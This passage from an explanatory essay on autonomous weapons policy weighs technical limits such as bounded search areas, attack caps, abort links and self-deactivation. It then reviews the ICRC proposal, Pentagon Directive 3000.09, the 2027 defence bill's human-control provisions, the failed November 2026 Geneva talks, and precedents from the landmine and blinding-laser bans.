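These figures are rough, because launchers mostly keep to roads but also keep moving during the search. Still, a commander with a five-minute-old sighting could accept a limit of one hour and a few dozen square kilometres and give up little. With the older sighting, the same limit would probably mean missing the launcher. Faster reporting therefore makes tight limits easier to accept, without requiring anyone to give up the decision to attack.

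### A cap on the number of attacks

A cap makes a weapon stop after a set number of attacks until a person resets it. In the earlier example, a hundred launchers with a shared fault could fire at the wrong targets up to 1,200 times in two minutes. With a cap of two shots each, the maximum would be 200. A cap could also interrupt an exchange of fire between two automated forces before they used up all their missiles.

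A cap on the number of shots is dangerous when an enemy fires many missiles at once. A ship that had to stop after two shots could be sunk by the third missile, so its captain would want a cap close to the largest attack the ship might face. A cap that high would give less protection against a fault. Single-use drones need no separate cap, because a commander who launches 20 of them has already limited the force to 20 attacks.

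### What an abort link can carry

An abort link lets a person call off a weapon after launch. It is the best protection against mistakes that become visible only in the last minute, and it also lets the person stop the attack if a ceasefire begins. But the person needs live video to spot an ambulance beside the target. Jamming can cut the link, and its transmissions help the enemy find the weapon.

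A link that carries only an order to stop is much harder to jam than one that carries live video. Video might need 2 million bits a second, while a recall signal might need only 20. The transmitter can then take 100,000 times as long to send each bit, and a good receiver might pick out the signal even when the jamming is 10,000 times as strong. In the earlier example, where the drone was 200 m from a jammer, the jamming was 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's signal, so the recall would get through. It would fail only within 100 m of the jammer.

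For a drone searching for targets 200 km away, the same jammer could block the signal from up to 2 km. A low-flying drone would also need a satellite or relay aircraft to receive a signal, and the enemy could attack those too. A digitally signed order of about 500 bits would take 25 seconds to arrive, which would be fast enough to announce a ceasefire or withdraw a faulty batch of drones. Nobody could see the ambulance, though, and the order would arrive too late to save it.

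### Switching off and testing

Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless after a set time. In 1907, the eighth Hague Convention required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, a 1996 CCW protocol allows no more than one in ten to fail to destroy itself within 30 days. It also requires a backup to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the first mechanism fails 10 per cent of the time, a backup that independently fails 1 per cent of the time would just meet the standard.

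A drone could also erase its targeting software when its time limit expired. This would make a captured drone less useful to an armed group, but the drone would miss any target that appeared later.

Realistic testing reduces the risk of faults that many weapons share. It doesn't slow a weapon's reactions, but it can take months. At 500 encounters a day, the 60,000 error-free encounters required in the earlier calculation would take 120 days. In Ukraine, the enemy's jamming and camouflage may have changed several times by then. An army could save time by testing each software update overnight on recorded scenes, and repeating the live tests only when the targets, the landscape or the software had changed substantially. The overnight tests could miss errors caused by new enemy tactics that the recordings don't include.

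### A ship and a hunting drone

The table applies these limits to a ship's automatic missile defence and to a drone that searches for launchers under heavy jamming.

| Limit | Main risks it reduces | What it gives up | Ship's missile defence | Jammed hunting drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military objects only | Civilian deaths, spread of software that hunts people | Attacks on infantry | Easy, since it shoots at missiles | Easy, since it looks for launchers |
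| Bounded area and time | Accidents | Targets that have moved | Easy | Affordable with fresh intelligence |
| Cap on attacks | Accidents that multiply, escalation | Defence against mass attack | Costly if the cap is low | Easy, with one warhead each |
| Abort link | Accidents, escalation, orders nobody can recall | Attacks under jamming, concealment | Easy, with a switch on board | Not reliable |
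| Self-deactivation | Late attacks, capture | Targets that appear late | Easy | Affordable |
| Realistic testing | Faults shared by many weapons | Months before troops get it | Affordable | Hard, because conditions change fast |

The ship can accept most of the limits because its operator sits near the weapon and controls it by cable, which radio jamming can't block. The operator may not have time to judge a fast missile but can switch the system off after it makes one mistake. The Phalanx gun's ammunition also limits how long it can keep firing. It fires about 75 rounds a second and holds about 1,550, so a runaway gun would be empty in about 21 seconds.

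The drone's designers can't make the same promise, because a drone that needed a working link to attack would be useless under jamming. Anyone who wants to permit a drone that attacks without a link therefore has to set the other limits more tightly. That means letting it search only briefly, in a small area where civilians are very unlikely to be, for a type of vehicle that is hard to confuse with anything else.

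None of these limits protects against a commander who wants to misuse the weapon and can change its settings. That requires safeguards on orders, such as signatures and approval by more than one person.

### The two-part proposal

The ICRC's 2021 position combines several of these limits with two bans. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any autonomous weapon that targets people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It would also confine them to situations without civilians and require human supervisors who can step in and switch the weapon off in time. Many states favour this combination of bans and limits, which diplomats call the two-tier approach, though they don't all agree that the bans should cover every autonomous weapon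 that targets people.

The ban on targeting people is fairly clear. It would have prohibited the ten quadcopters in Ukraine's reported 2024 test, but not automatic missile defences. The ban on unpredictable weapons is vaguer, because every weapon is somewhat unpredictable and the proposal sets no error rate above which a weapon becomes illegal. The clearest case of an unpredictable weapon is one whose software keeps learning in battle, so the weapon in use is no longer the one testers approved. The United States can also reply, with some justification, that the law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target.

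Supervision is the most restrictive part of the proposal. If it means that a person must always be able to intervene, it rules out drones that hunt for targets while their communications are jammed, even over unpopulated areas. Diplomats could require supervision "where feasible", but armies would then have an excuse to drop it whenever jamming was heavy.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense has turned some of these limits into rules for American forces. Under the directive, weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do this, it must break off the attack or get input from its operator, so a drone that has lost its link must break off. Testers must use realistic conditions, assume an enemy who adapts, and check that later software changes have not weakened important safety features.

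Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. A substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. So does adding an autonomous mode to a weapon without one, unless an exemption applies. The exemption for ships' missile defences also covers supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, but no exemption covers an autonomous weapon meant to kill people.

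The directive still bans no type of weapon, though people inside and outside the Pentagon often think it does, according to Lawfare. It also doesn't set a maximum number of attacks or require a radio link. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised these waivers and the ambiguity of key terms. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and advocates said its flowchart and working group would help developers through the process.

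Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had needed a review. In August 2023 an official said the process had started but the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The lack of reviews by 2019 could mean that the prospect of one deterred developers, or that they designed their weapons to fit an exemption.

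*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials said that weapons and other projects with AI did not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's guidelines. The projects surveyed included software for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

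### The update due in September 2026

The White House ordered the update on 5 June, in the memorandum NSPM-11, and set a deadline of 3 September. No reliable public report shows that the Pentagon had issued it by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, so outsiders cannot tell what has changed.

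The memorandum leaves unclear what a revision might contain. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean shorter reviews. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone with no communications link would fail that test if the Pentagon applied it to each flight, but might pass if correcting the software before the next flight were enough.

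Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That arrangement makes it more important that the public can see the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger a hurried update would pose to American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement.

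The memorandum also orders annual review, which is sensible because the software changes so fast, but it means a limit in the directive may last only a year. Congress could make some limits last longer by putting them into law.

### The human-control rules in the defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The committee endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but attached conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

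The draft would put the directive's review process into law, along with its phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. It would add more concrete requirements for human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that returns the weapon to manual control. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place, which could begin to supply the accident data that nobody now has. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although AI could still help to choose nuclear targets.

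Much of the text came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also includes parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly wants to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The bill's effect would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted "a way to intervene." If the phrase means that a person must be able to stop the weapon throughout its flight, the bill would forbid a drone that hunts for targets while its communications are jammed. If a timer set before launch is enough, the bill would change little for such a drone beyond record-keeping.

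The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking these weapons, but testing also needs money, and the administration's budget request for that office was two-thirds lower. The Pentagon's leaders have also been moving towards fewer restrictions. In January, Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association noted that this order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

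The rules are not yet law. Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun, and it isn't clear whether the human-control provisions will be in the final version.

### Geneva, November 2026

States tried to agree on international limits at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had called for a treaty by 2026. Most governments at the conference backed a more modest plan to start negotiating a legally binding protocol and finish by 2028. About a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to Jurist.

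The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. A similar failure occurred five years earlier, when the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the opponents, according to *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, Fortune, 2021). This time the main objections came from the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

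*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text became weaker. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had marked all the operative parts as disputed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

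The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Thöni is partly right, because the experts now have to produce a text. But they must agree on it by consensus, so any government that would have vetoed a treaty in November can still veto one in 2028.

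The American position on military AI in general has hardened. The United States voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Washington said the 2025 resolution risked leading to an unwelcome system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

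### Could anyone check the software?

Opponents of a treaty argue that nobody could verify it. Inspectors can count missile silos and take samples at a chemical plant, but an army could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous by changing a setting after the inspectors left.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial answer in 2013. A state would record the data and the human decision behind each attack, keep the record secret, and deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. If investigators later questioned an attack, the state would show them the record, and they could recalculate the code to check that nobody had altered the record since the hash was deposited. This wouldn't prove that the original record was true or that the state had recorded every attack.

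Some limits are easier to check because they depend on hardware. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could see from wreckage that the drones had no antennas for an operator's commands. They could also estimate a drone's range and endurance from its battery. A treaty limiting these features would be easier to enforce than one requiring "meaningful human control", but would also restrict many remotely piloted weapons that nobody wants to ban.

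### If a rival cheats

States also fear that they would obey limits while their enemies did not. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* identifies this fear as a main obstacle to agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI rules would hold back the United States more than China, which it accuses of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. That argument concerns AI in general, and trade is an imperfect guide to arms control. But CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes both the United States and China as abandoning efforts to restrain military AI.

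How much a side could gain by cheating depends on the limit. An army that lets its weapons search too large an area risks hitting its own troops, so it has a reason to limit the search area whatever its enemy does. But a side that broke a ban on targeting people could attack infantry despite jamming, while its enemy could not. The enemy could load similar software within days if it already had the drones and had kept the software ready. That would reduce the advantage of cheating but also make the ban fragile, because each side would know how quickly the other could abandon it.

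### Landmines and blinding lasers

The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. States adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely, although China and the United States had been developing them. The ban has no inspections, yet there has since been no well-documented case of an army using these lasers to blind enemy soldiers. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies gave up little and kept the lasers they valued for guiding bombs and measuring distances. A ban on all autonomous weapons would require them to give up a great deal.

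After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only weak rules on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside the convention, and 122 states signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, partly because of clearance and the end of several wars.

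After war returned to Europe, casualties from landmines and other explosive remnants passed 6,000 in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, have since left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their governments had accepted the ban when they felt fairly safe, and they left when they decided that keeping it had become too dangerous. States near a stronger enemy would probably treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way, especially if those weapons made up for a shortage of soldiers.

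Supporters of a treaty could now follow Canada's example, and Løvold thinks governments serious about binding rules will have to leave the CCW. They could then write a stronger text that neither Russia nor the United States could veto. The treaty would not bind either country, but it could still affect what members buy, what their companies sell and which weapons they let allies station on their territory.

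Armed groups would not be parties either. About fifty have signed pledges against anti-personnel mines through Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, usually to gain recognition or local support. Others made their own mines when factory-made ones became scarce, and improvised mines have caused many of the casualties in recent years. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also restrain some armed groups but not others.
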